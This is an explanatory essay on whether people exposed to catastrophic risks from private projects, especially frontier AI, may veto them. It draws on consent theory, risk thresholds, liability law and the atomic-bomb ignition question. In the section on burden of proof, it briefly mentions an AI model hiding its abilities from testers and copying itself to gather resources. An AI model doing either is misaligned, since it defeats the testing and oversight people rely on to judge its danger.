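# Can outsiders veto a private project whose failure could be catastrophic?

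## What a veto by outsiders would be

Some private projects could kill many people who have no part in them. The usual examples are nuclear reactors, laboratories that work on dangerous viruses, schemes to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere, and the most capable AI systems. A veto by outsiders would be the power to stop such a project by refusing permission. Philosophers, lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the people at risk have that power, whether they ought to have it, and who should use it on their behalf.

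Suppose a company in California believes its project has a small chance of killing people all over the world. A nurse in Nairobi who does not work for the company, owns no shares in it and buys nothing from it hears about the project and says no to it.

The case resembles a real one. When the AI developer Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened. Some readers took Hubinger's for marketing ahead of the share sale, but Axios noted that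 prominent people in the field had given similar odds for years.

If the nurse's refusal counted, the company would have to stop even if every other person alive were in favour. About eight billion people would have the same power to stop it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, concluded that a veto for each person would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people. The rule would also apply to everyday activities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), every resident of a town could forbid every other resident to drive there, resulting in a "society of stalemates".

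If her refusal counted for nothing, the company's directors alone would decide what risk she runs. Häggström compares AI developers with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows the real probability for AI and the benefits could be far greater than five minutes saved, but it shows that the company's position is odd, because most people would expect the driver to ask.

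### Outsiders, risks and catastrophes

A third party, or outsider, is anyone exposed to a project's hazards who does not run it, fund it, work on it or buy from it. Shareholders can sell, employees can quit and customers can buy elsewhere, so none of them is a third party, although paying for a chatbot hardly amounts to accepting a risk of being killed by it. People not yet born are also third parties if the damage lasts, but they cannot be consulted.

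Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) uses Russian roulette as an example of risk imposition without harm. Someone loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. The shooter has still plainly wronged the sleeper, and a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent it.

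Making toast also imposes a risk. The toaster could start a fire that kills a neighbour, though Smith puts the odds at one in billions, and no neighbour has a right to forbid making toast. Any theory of the veto has to distinguish the revolver from the toaster, and it can't do so by the size of the probability alone. A shooter who picks at random from a hundred thousand revolvers, only one of them loaded, imposes a tiny risk and still does wrong.

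Small risks also add up when many people bear them. In another example Smith discusses, someone dumps poison into a river above a million people, each of whom then faces a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is nearly two in three. A worldwide catastrophe is different because the nurse and everyone else would die in the same event. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people will most likely harm nobody, and it gives each person only a very small worry. Häggström calculates that it would kill 8,000 people on average. He doesn't treat that average as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

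A catastrophic hazard is a possible harm so large or irreversible that the builder could not repair or pay for it. Writers on AI more often define catastrophe by the number of victims, and their thresholds vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10 percent of the world's population and reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity never recovers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a million deaths, where earlier forecasters had used 800 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's criteria, which are closer to the definition based on repair because they cover outcomes that are immediate or that no feasible measure could remedy.

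The ability to pay matters because compensation is the usual answer to people who object to a risk. At an illustrative one million dollars a life, a million deaths would cost a trillion dollars, about what investors expected Anthropic to be worth when it filed. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

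### Moral, legal and practical vetoes

A veto is the power to stop a project by refusing permission, and it can be moral, legal or practical. A moral veto is a justified claim that the project stop, such as the sleeper has against the shooter. A legal veto is a power to stop the project that the law grants, such as a planning authority's power to refuse a factory its permit. A practical veto is the ability to stop the project, such as a crowd has when it blocks the only road to a building site, whether or not it has a right to be there.

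A moral, legal or practical veto can exist without the other two. The sleeper has a moral veto but no practical one, because sleeping people cannot act on their claims. The dispute is over whether the nurse has a moral veto. She has no practical veto, and as a foreigner she cannot vote for the legislators who might create a legal one.

Legal vetoes also differ in who holds them and whether anyone can override them. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any member of parliament could end the session and void everything it had passed. Congress can override an American president's veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. A veto for outsiders could belong to each person at risk, to a majority of them, or to a body that acts for them all, and these would be very different powers. The absurd results in the nurse's case come from giving each person a veto.

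### From being told to being able to refuse

In practice, outsiders usually get something weaker than a veto. In the classic ranking, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) studied American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes and sorted public involvement into eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein called the third and fourth rungs, informing and consultation, tokenism when officials offer nothing more. The seventh rung, delegated power, includes a citizen veto as a fallback if negotiation fails.

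A person with a right to be informed can find out about the danger. The nurse can do so by reading Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors, but this gives her no power to prevent it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, arguing that publication does not make a company accountable to the people its decisions affect.

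Consultation adds a duty to listen. According to the European Commission's summary, the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions, guarantees the public access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice. Its preamble refers to authorities taking "due account" of the public's concerns (text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO 2005). An authority can do this and still approve the project. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials asked some 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, then offered this as proof that the residents had taken part in planning. Consultation does sometimes change a plan. Officials in Denver wanted to teach poor residents to avoid overpriced local shops. The residents told them that the shops gave credit nobody else would give, and the officials agreed to set up credit institutions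 instead.

Compensation is not on the ladder and doesn't fit neatly between its rungs, because a builder can owe money to people whose opinion nobody sought. It helps by making danger expensive for the builder. But the builder still decides whether to go ahead, and a catastrophic hazard is by definition one whose damage the builder cannot pay for.

Representation lets outsiders take part in a decision through somebody else. Their influence depends largely on how many seats their representatives hold. A few hand-picked residents on a board are easy to outvote, an arrangement Arnstein called placation. Residents in Philadelphia used a practical power, the threat to protest against the city's application for federal money, to win formal power. They got five of the eleven seats on the planning committee and the right to hold back any plan until the city had settled its differences with them.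 Even then, federal law left the final decision to the elected city council.

Worldwide risks make representation harder, since no council represents both the nurse and the Californians. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes committees with veto power over research and addresses the objection that nobody appointed them. The proposed remedies include public meetings, appeals, fixed terms and leadership by affected communities. Research communities could also elect members, but that would give the vote to the people whose work the committee is supposed to check. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tries to derive a society's consent from its members' consent using formal rules. One rule withholds society's consent from any option that only a few people accept. How much support is enough depends on the application, and the nurse, as one person among many, could not block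 anything alone.

A veto is stronger than all of these but narrower than control, because its holder cannot redesign the project or choose a safer one. Still, threatening to refuse can win changes to the project, so people who never mean to use a veto may want one.

### Why it matters who owns the project

Arnstein's residents could vote out some of the public officials they were dealing with. The nurse is dealing with a company whose owners keep much of the gain if the project succeeds, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

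Suppose a project will almost certainly earn its owners $100 billion but has a 1 percent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 1 percent of $50 trillion, or $500 billion. The owners can lose no more than the company, which might be worth another $100 billion, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion and the project looks like an excellent bet to them. It is a bad bet for the world unless people outside the company gain at least about $400 billion from it. The owners do have one reason to be careful that an upstream polluter lacks, because a project that could kill everyone could kill them too.

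People outside the company may well gain a great deal. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's case to investors included cures for diseases and higher productivity across the economy, and its founders wrote that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Those benefits affect whether the nurse has a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to justify everyday risks as an exchange. Drivers endanger one another, but each gets to drive, and a person can accept the arrangement if it is fair and works to her advantage. The nurse has no project of her own that endangers the company, so any fair exchange would have to come from her share of the benefits, and the company has more say than she does over that share.

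An uneven spread of risk is not enough to condemn a project. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that the risks of large facilities tend to be involuntary, unlike the risks of a fatty diet. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that the people most vulnerable to AI are not the ones responsible for preventing harm. The study notes that the same is true of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, but that those older industries have mechanisms for holding the responsible parties to their duty, which AI lacks.

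In a November 2025 interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI. He conceded that "no one" had elected him. Bolt's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) takes up that admission and reports that Amodei nonetheless opposes leaving AI's future to voters. Public ownership would not automatically help the nurse, however. Before the American government tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that they thought it very unlikely but could not fully rule it out, and that the government went ahead with the test. Nobody in Nairobi had a say in that decision.

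Private ownership also lets people try an idea without first persuading their neighbours or a ministry, and much of the wealth that technology has created came from people doing so. A veto would put that freedom at risk, along with the some independence from the state that ownership gives a company. In February 2026 the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, after the company had tried to set "red lines" for the government's use of its technology. Amodei called the move "retaliatory and punitive" in CBS News' *Full interview*. A company that needed the government's permission to exist would have found it harder to refuse the Pentagon, though the same independence also lets Anthropic ignore outsiders such as the nurse.

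### Three views and four disputes

On one view, everyone at risk must agree before the project goes ahead, much as a patient must agree to surgery. On another, builders may proceed without asking but must pay for any harm they do. Lawyers would say that a liability rule protects outsiders in this case, because they can claim money for harm, whereas a property rule would let them refuse the project. On a third view, the public decides through government, by permits, bans or public ownership. Daalder defends a strong version of this view in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, suggesting that the European Union buy Anthropic.

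People who hold these views disagree about four things. The first is when a personal choice, such as what to build with one's own money, becomes a choice that belongs to everyone. The second is what follows from the ban on private nuclear weapons, and whether pathogens, climate engineering or AI are similar enough to such weapons for the same rule to apply. The third is the risk of error, since a veto can stop a vaccine as easily as a disaster. The fourth is how to interpret the results in past cases where outsiders had a veto, which those who favour a veto and those who fear one read differently.

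## The view that everyone put at risk must agree

Some people believe that dangerous projects should follow medicine's rule of informed consent, so that everyone put at risk must agree. Under that rule, a patient hears what a treatment involves and what could go wrong, and then has the final say. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. Similarly, on this view, a company whose project could kill a nurse in Nairobi needs permission from her and from everyone else it could kill.

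### What a person loses when nothing happens

The case for requiring consent from everyone at risk rests on the claim that exposing people to danger wrongs them even if nobody gets hurt. Most people accept this when someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person and the gun doesn't fire. It is harder to say what the sleeper has lost, and the answer affects how much a veto should cover.

Some philosophers hold that the risk is itself a harm. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that deliberately putting people at risk without their consent can both wrong them and harm them. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) examines the idea that a risk leaves people worse off because it frustrates their preferences or sets back their interests, and disputes that this is what makes imposing the risk wrong. A person who is put at risk while asleep, then wakes up healthy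 and never learns of it, is an awkward case for the idea. Fear can't account for the harm either. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek leaves emotional distress out of his account because a wrong that lies in the risk cannot depend on the risk's side effects.

The more promising explanation is that the sleeper loses a choice. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, imagines a stranger drugging its short-sighted author in a dark alley and correcting the author's eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation succeeded completely, the author would have a grievance, because the stranger made a decision that belonged to someone else. The essay applies this to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can. These companies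 promise that everyone will benefit if they succeed. The essay replies that people may bet their own lives on a fortune but not other people's, whatever they promise to share afterwards.

This is the best argument for a veto, because it explains why neither a promised benefit nor compensation can replace permission. Its weakness is that the stranger in the alley certainly cuts into somebody's eyes, while a company that creates a one-in-a-million danger will most likely never injure anyone. The essay also stops short of an absolute rule, allowing that low enough odds of extinction and large enough benefits might outweigh the harm of not asking.

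Häggström's taxi driver, who asks the passengers before jumping the drawbridge, shows how consent works in good conditions. The passengers are few, they are all present and they understand the danger, and refusing would delay them by five minutes. Häggström wrote in August 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to release the model GPT-5. Häggström argues that Altman must show more restraint than the driver because the probability of disaster is unknown, the stakes are higher and Altman has not asked the people at risk. The unknown probability and the failure to ask do seem to call for more restraint. The higher stakes are a more debatable reason, because they include the good that a useful product does for millions of people.

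### The objection from industrialization

A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that its basic argument would also condemn industrialization. The people who built the first factories changed the lives of billions who never agreed to it, but the commenter counts technological progress among the main reasons people live better than they used to. The commenter granted that industrialization might in some sense be an act of aggression, but said a policy of stopping it could have done more harm than good.

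The essay had already conceded part of this. Its author wrote that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention, and asked only that inventors think hard before going ahead. But the commenter set aside the danger that an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. Early factories killed many workers and polluted many rivers, but they carried no serious risk of killing everyone at once. The objection therefore has force against a right to be spared unwelcome change, but little against a right not to be put at risk.

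Another of the essay's thought experiments weakens the case for unanimity more than its author seems to have intended. An inventor has a powerful AI that works exactly as designed and is ready to be switched on. All eight billion people file past, hear a calm explanation of what the AI will do, and may each shoot the inventor without punishment. The author guesses that the inventor would be dead before the hundredth person. The example is meant to show how hostile such a project looks from outside, but because the AI works, some people would be objecting to the end of work or even of death rather than to the risk of failure. If one of the first hundred people would block a project that cures ageing, a rule of unanimous consent does not separate reckless projects from good ones.

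### Why medical consent does not scale up

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) starts from every person's right not to be exposed to risk. Only a fair exchange of risks, such as the one between drivers, can override this right. But three years later he argued that informed consent is the wrong tool for protecting groups.

Part of the difficulty is that, unlike a surgeon, who knows who the patient is, people planning a risky project may not know whom to ask. *How Solar Geoengineering is Clouding Issues of Tribal Consent* (Beaumont, 2024) describes two balloons that flew from Reno, Nevada, to Northern California in February 2023, releasing a small amount of sulfur dioxide, a gas that cools the planet when volcanoes emit it. The flight raised questions about the authority of Native American tribes, and anyone wanting to ask permission first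 would have had to guess where the wind would take the balloons. This difficulty shrinks as the hazard grows, because a project that could kill everyone would need the agreement of every living person.

The veto itself causes more trouble. A patient who refuses an operation decides only about their own body, and the person in the next bed can still have it. But the nurse's refusal would bind everyone else, including people who might die without what the project could provide. Yet Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, says a weaker power than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

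Hansson's most important complaint is that consent comes too late. A patient usually says yes or no to a treatment the doctor has already chosen. If the public has the same role, it can accept or refuse a finished plan but cannot help work out the alternatives. The residents of a valley might reject a chemical plant but accept a smaller one, or the same one 20 miles away, and a yes-or-no question about the original plan would not reveal this.

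Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, argues that people dispute the aims of technology more than the aims of medicine. Patients rarely question whether health is worth having, so a doctor can get valid consent without debating it first. Opponents of 3G phone masts complained about the radiation they had to live with, but they also said that the old network was good enough and that the new masts were "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need a fuller procedure than medical ones, including discussion of whether anybody needs the product, but that each individual should have less power to settle the outcome.

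Hansson thinks informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. That is little help to outsiders, since customers and employees could already choose not to deal with the company.

### Consent without asking

Some defenders of large projects reply that people can consent without anyone asking them. The most careful discussion of this concerns climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Under the Oxford Principles, which academics proposed for the field, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, points out that this requirement relies on only one of at least three kinds of consent.

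Explicit consent, the kind a surgeon needs, means that a person who understands the proposal actually says yes. It gives the strongest justification because the decision becomes partly that person's own. It could work for a small experiment with a handful of neighbours, but not for a change to the whole atmosphere. People not yet born cannot say yes, scientists know too little about the effects to inform anyone properly, and agreement is hard to call voluntary when nobody can avoid the change.

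Implied consent relies on what people have already accepted. If the nurse rides a motorcycle taxi to work, a company might calculate her yearly chance of dying on it and argue that she has accepted any other danger of the same size. At most, this justifies risks that closely resemble the one she chose. The company's project may not qualify, because she accepted the motorcycle's danger in order to get a ride and may gain nothing from the project. The method also lets whoever measures the risk decide for everyone else. Wong adds that it needs an objective measure of risk, which is missing when nobody knows the probabilities, and that people do not apply their marketplace values to every other part of life.

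Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under stated conditions, for example if they were fully rational and did not know how the plan would affect them personally. Philosophers use it to justify institutions and general principles, and it is practical because nobody has to be contacted. But people who would have agreed under those conditions have not actually agreed. If the plan is justified because the imagined conditions are fair, the consent adds nothing to the justification. People with different ideas of a good life may also reject those conditions.

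Which kind of consent a person prefers depends on their politics. Wong, drawing on the anthropologist Steve Rayner, connects explicit consent with direct democracy, implied consent with markets and hypothetical consent with hierarchies. Someone who believes in elected representatives may think it is enough that people would accept the institutions that make the decision. Wong does not choose between the three kinds and warns against assuming that explicit consent is the only respectable option. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whose work Wong discusses, proposed informed consent as a rule for climate engineering research in 2009. By 2013 they had given it up in favour of decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

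Wong's own distinctions reveal a gap in this retreat. Consent can make a decision legitimate, and it can also justify a danger to the particular person who bears it. Wong concentrates on legitimacy. A body that the nurse would have approved of under ideal conditions might be entitled to decide, but it would still owe her a reason for risking her life in particular. Only explicit consent gives her a veto, because with the other two kinds somebody else works out her answer.

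### When a refusal does not count

Even an explicit refusal may not block a project. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that people can lose the authority to refuse. They discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and critics who say it must not go ahead without the consent of states and their citizens. In their view, a refusal can be overridden when the people refusing are the primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis.

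People who cause a problem may lose their right to veto a risky remedy, just as a man who sets fire to an apartment block cannot forbid the fire brigade to break down his door. This argument limits the veto less than it seems to, because people who did little to cause the problem keep their say, and they include most of the world's poor. Even in a high-emitting country, children and poor families never decided anything about the power stations, so the country's responsibility is not necessarily theirs. The argument also applies only when the project would relieve a crisis that the outsiders helped cause. A company that creates a new danger in order to sell a new product can't use it to dismiss their refusal.

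### Only risks above a threshold

Without some limit, a right against risk would forbid driving and making toast, so its defenders usually restrict it to risks large enough to matter. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the obvious way to do this, which is to give each right a probability below which it no longer applies. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that the people who impose risks have rights too, so a sensible rule has to leave them some freedom to act.

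Nobody has found a convincing place to put the limit. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two ways to keep a right against risk from bringing ordinary life to a halt. One is to apply the right only above a threshold of risk, and the other is to let people infringe it as long as they compensate for doing so. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that, without an adequate account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems to defeat the right.

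The limit on risk cannot be zero. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to a project with one chance in a million trillion trillion of ending civilization. The question becomes difficult at one chance in a million, which means 8,000 deaths on average. A limit of one in eight billion would reduce that average to one death, but no engineer could show that a new technology meets it.

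Much depends on whether a limit on risk applies to each person or to everyone together. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 1,000 inhabitants of a village, and another has the same chance of killing everybody on Earth. Each person exposed to either project faces the same risk from it, so a limit on personal risk treats the two alike. Measured in expected deaths, the second is eight million times worse. A veto held by individuals fits naturally with the personal measure, which ignores the size of the catastrophe.

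In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2 percent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the chance of human extinction that a person would accept from AI development as a whole, and reports that Aaronson's reasons include the hope that AI would save people from other dangers. Aaronson's original definition mentions only knowledge, some of which AI has since provided. In May 2026, he reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a Google DeepMind system had settled nine more of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

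Whichever definition one uses, a Faust parameter describes the risk one person would accept. No one may expose the nurse to a 2 percent risk just because Aaronson would accept it, since she may care less about quantum gravity than he does. If everyone at risk must agree, the limit is the lowest Faust parameter of anyone on Earth, and among eight billion people there is surely someone who would accept no added risk.

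### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk from each project also fails when there are many projects. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk of extinction were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from every other company, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

If each release carries a 2 percent risk and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. That chance is 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35, so the 35th release takes the total risk past one half. To keep the total risk at 2 percent over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or roughly one in 1,700.

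It is a strong assumption that the risks of successive releases are independent. Suppose the 2 percent is the chance that models of a certain kind are deadly at all. Then either the first release kills everyone or none of them does, and the total risk stays at 2 percent however many follow. AI probably falls between these two cases, because successive models share methods but each can also do things the previous one could not. Either way, an outsider who agrees to a 2 percent risk from one release has not agreed to the next one, let alone to 35. A workable limit would have to cover the whole series, including releases by competitors, and no single company controls that total.

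### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, are said to have set a limit of this kind. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the work, considered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, starting a reaction that would spread around the world.

Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces more energy than it loses. The physicists calculated that it would always lose more, because hot air radiates energy too quickly. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, gave another reason in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. A bomb's inert material is many times heavier than its explosive core, so its surroundings get much less hot than its centre, and nuclear reactions depend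 very strongly on temperature.

In a 1959 magazine feature, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been above about three in a million. She wrote that it was slightly lower, and the work went on. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant nearly 7,000 deaths on average.

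The figure is unreliable. Buck reported it secondhand, 14 years after the test, and later accounts give different numbers. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives one in three million, while the historian James Hershberg, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, gives three in ten million. According to Inside Science, when a professor of radiation physics repeated Buck's number in the 1970s, Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that he had been completely certain of this before the test.

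Häggström accepts that the atmosphere could not have caught fire but maintains that the people in charge did not know it. Three physicists wrote up the calculations in a report dated 1946, a year after the test, and ended it by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". That is hard to reconcile with Bethe's certainty, unless the physicists were just being careful about a calculation they believed. Even a proof that seems sound may contain a mistake, and for someone in Nairobi in 1945 that chance was the whole risk. She could not check the calculation because the work was secret. If Buck was right, a few men also decided for everyone else what odds were acceptable.

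### Who has to prove that the risk is small

When nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, a risk threshold is useless until somebody decides who must show whether a project falls below it. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. This is reasonable because the developers chose to create the danger and know the most about it, and there will be no second attempt if they are wrong about extinction.

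In 2023 Aaronson leaned against requiring such agreement. He suggested that curiosity and wonder should outweigh fear until chatbots had done at least a tiny fraction of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. To those who asked who gave OpenAI the right to unleash its models, he replied that nobody gave anyone the right to unleash the printing press either, and he asked what right anyone had to take the models away now. Waiting for evidence of harm made sense for the chatbots of 2023. It also makes sense for toasters, because manufacturers can learn from a few house fires and build better ones. It is a poor rule for a hazard whose first accident could leave no chance to correct the mistake.

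Yet a demand for proof can amount to a ban, and Häggström himself explains why AI developers cannot currently meet it. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use. A clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so some of the danger arises before they have results. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model "is probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Häggström sees a similarity to the bomb report. But the bomb's designers could use physics they understood to calculate the energy that burning air would gain and lose. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so a strict burden of proof might have allowed the bomb test but blocked GPT-4.

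Someone would also have to decide who judges the proof. Outsiders gain nothing if the developer judges it. But if each outsider judges it, all eight billion people have a veto again, because anyone can say that the evidence is not good enough.

### Consent by vote

Häggström finds the medical idea of individual consent badly suited to projects that affect whole societies, but he does not accept that AI companies may go ahead without the democratic consent of the population. The risk of extinction is not his only reason. He expects that even if everything works, the technology will disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people who never approved it.

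He sets two demanding conditions, that elections centre on the risks of AI and that voters understand the subject. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met, although he cited polls suggesting that a quiet majority in the West wanted to slow the race towards superintelligence. Poll answers do not count as consent or refusal in his sense, because respondents may know little about the question and their answers are not binding.

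A vote avoids the paralysis that individual vetoes would cause, and if people can vote on alternatives, it also answers Hansson's complaint about finished plans. But it avoids paralysis by giving up the claim that made the nurse's case strong, that nobody may risk her life without her agreement. She would have no vote in an American election. In a worldwide election, she could vote no, lose and face the same danger, so Hansson would not call the result informed consent.

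## The view that builders may proceed and pay for any harm

Under the opposite rule, the company in California could build whatever it liked with its own money, without anyone's permission. The nurse in Nairobi could not stop the project, but if it injured her, she could sue and the company would have to compensate her.

### The case for not asking

People start businesses, publish books and move to new towns without asking the strangers affected, and supporters of this view see no reason to treat inventors differently. Opponents can always imagine a disaster, but many of these disasters never happen. For example, people sued to stop particle colliders because they feared the machines would destroy the Earth. If the people who introduced steam engines or electric light had needed everyone's agreement, they would probably never have got it.

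Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a current version of the argument in *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). It recalls an 1889 cartoon of a crowd watching in horror as a dead telegraph lineman smoulders in a tangle of electric wires, and is thankful that nobody responded with a moratorium on electricity. It opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to halt construction of AI data centres until the country has strong safeguards. The magazine accepts that AI could help governments spy on people or kill them, but it calls slowing AI down with regulation "dangerous and counterproductive" and wants developers to train their models to respect life and liberty instead.

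Electricity is a favourable example for this view because, like Aaronson's toasters, it killed only a few people at a time. Asbestos and leaded petrol also went ahead without anyone's permission, and they harmed a great many people before governments restricted them.

Liability is meant to discourage mistakes like these. A company that must pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to spend a dollar on safety whenever that dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. After that, tugboat owners had a reason to buy radios, even though no cargo owner could keep a tug in port.

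### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the standard legal account of this choice. The law has to decide who holds an entitlement, such as a right to breathe clean air or a right to pollute it, and then how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy it by paying a price set by a court or another public body. For example, a homeowner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, but not to a government that wants the land for a road and pays for it.

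Property rules work badly when one project needs the agreement of many people. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a town of 100,000 people wants to turn a piece of land into a park. Each resident would pay $100, so the town can offer $10 million. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all, so everyone could gain from a sale. But if half the owners demand $13,000 in the hope of a bigger share, the total price rises to $10.5 million and the town can't afford the park. Under a liability rule, a public body sets the price, so nobody can hold out.

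Getting consent in advance is even harder for accidents. If people had a property right not to be accidentally injured, drivers would have to find everyone they might hit and buy the right to injure them. The cost of these negotiations would end many worthwhile activities.

Calabresi and Melamed would keep some vetoes rather than replace them all with prices. A thief could have made the owner an offer, so the law punishes theft instead of just charging thieves for what they took. Official prices can also be wrong. An owner who says that a $10,000 plot is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing, or he may love the place, and a court has no good way to tell which.

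The best-known American example of a liability rule is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, which New York's highest court decided in 1970. Neighbours of a cement plant outside Albany had sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The court agreed that the plant was a nuisance, which under the state's earlier cases would normally have entitled the neighbours to an order shutting it down. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep running as long as its owner paid them that amount. One judge dissented, arguing that the majority was in effect selling the company a licence to go on harming its neighbours.

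A veto would have let any one neighbour demand a large part of the plant's value for a small piece of land. Damages avoid this. They also test whether a business is worth the harm it does, because a factory that cannot make a profit after paying for its pollution should probably close. The test worked for the cement plant because the court could put a figure on the harm and the company, whose plant had cost more than 240 times as much as the damages, could easily pay it.

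### Nozick on risk and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defended a state that does little more than protect people's rights, but his chapter on risk only partly supports builders. He describes each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without consent if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than before.

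He gives several reasons why compensation is not always enough. One is that paying only for the harm divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to lay a pipe under a garden, and the owner would accept anything over $200. If they had to negotiate, they would settle on a price in between. If the company can dig first and compensate the owner later, it pays $200 and keeps the whole $800 gain.

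Fear is another reason to forbid some acts rather than allow them with compensation. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the money was worth the injury. But suppose a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000." He will spend the month afraid, and if the stranger leaves him alone he will get nothing for it. If assault were allowed as long as attackers compensated their victims, nobody would compensate the other people who had been afraid. Nozick concludes that the public may forbid acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. He contrasts these with taking someone's car for a while, which would not frighten an owner who was sure of full payment.

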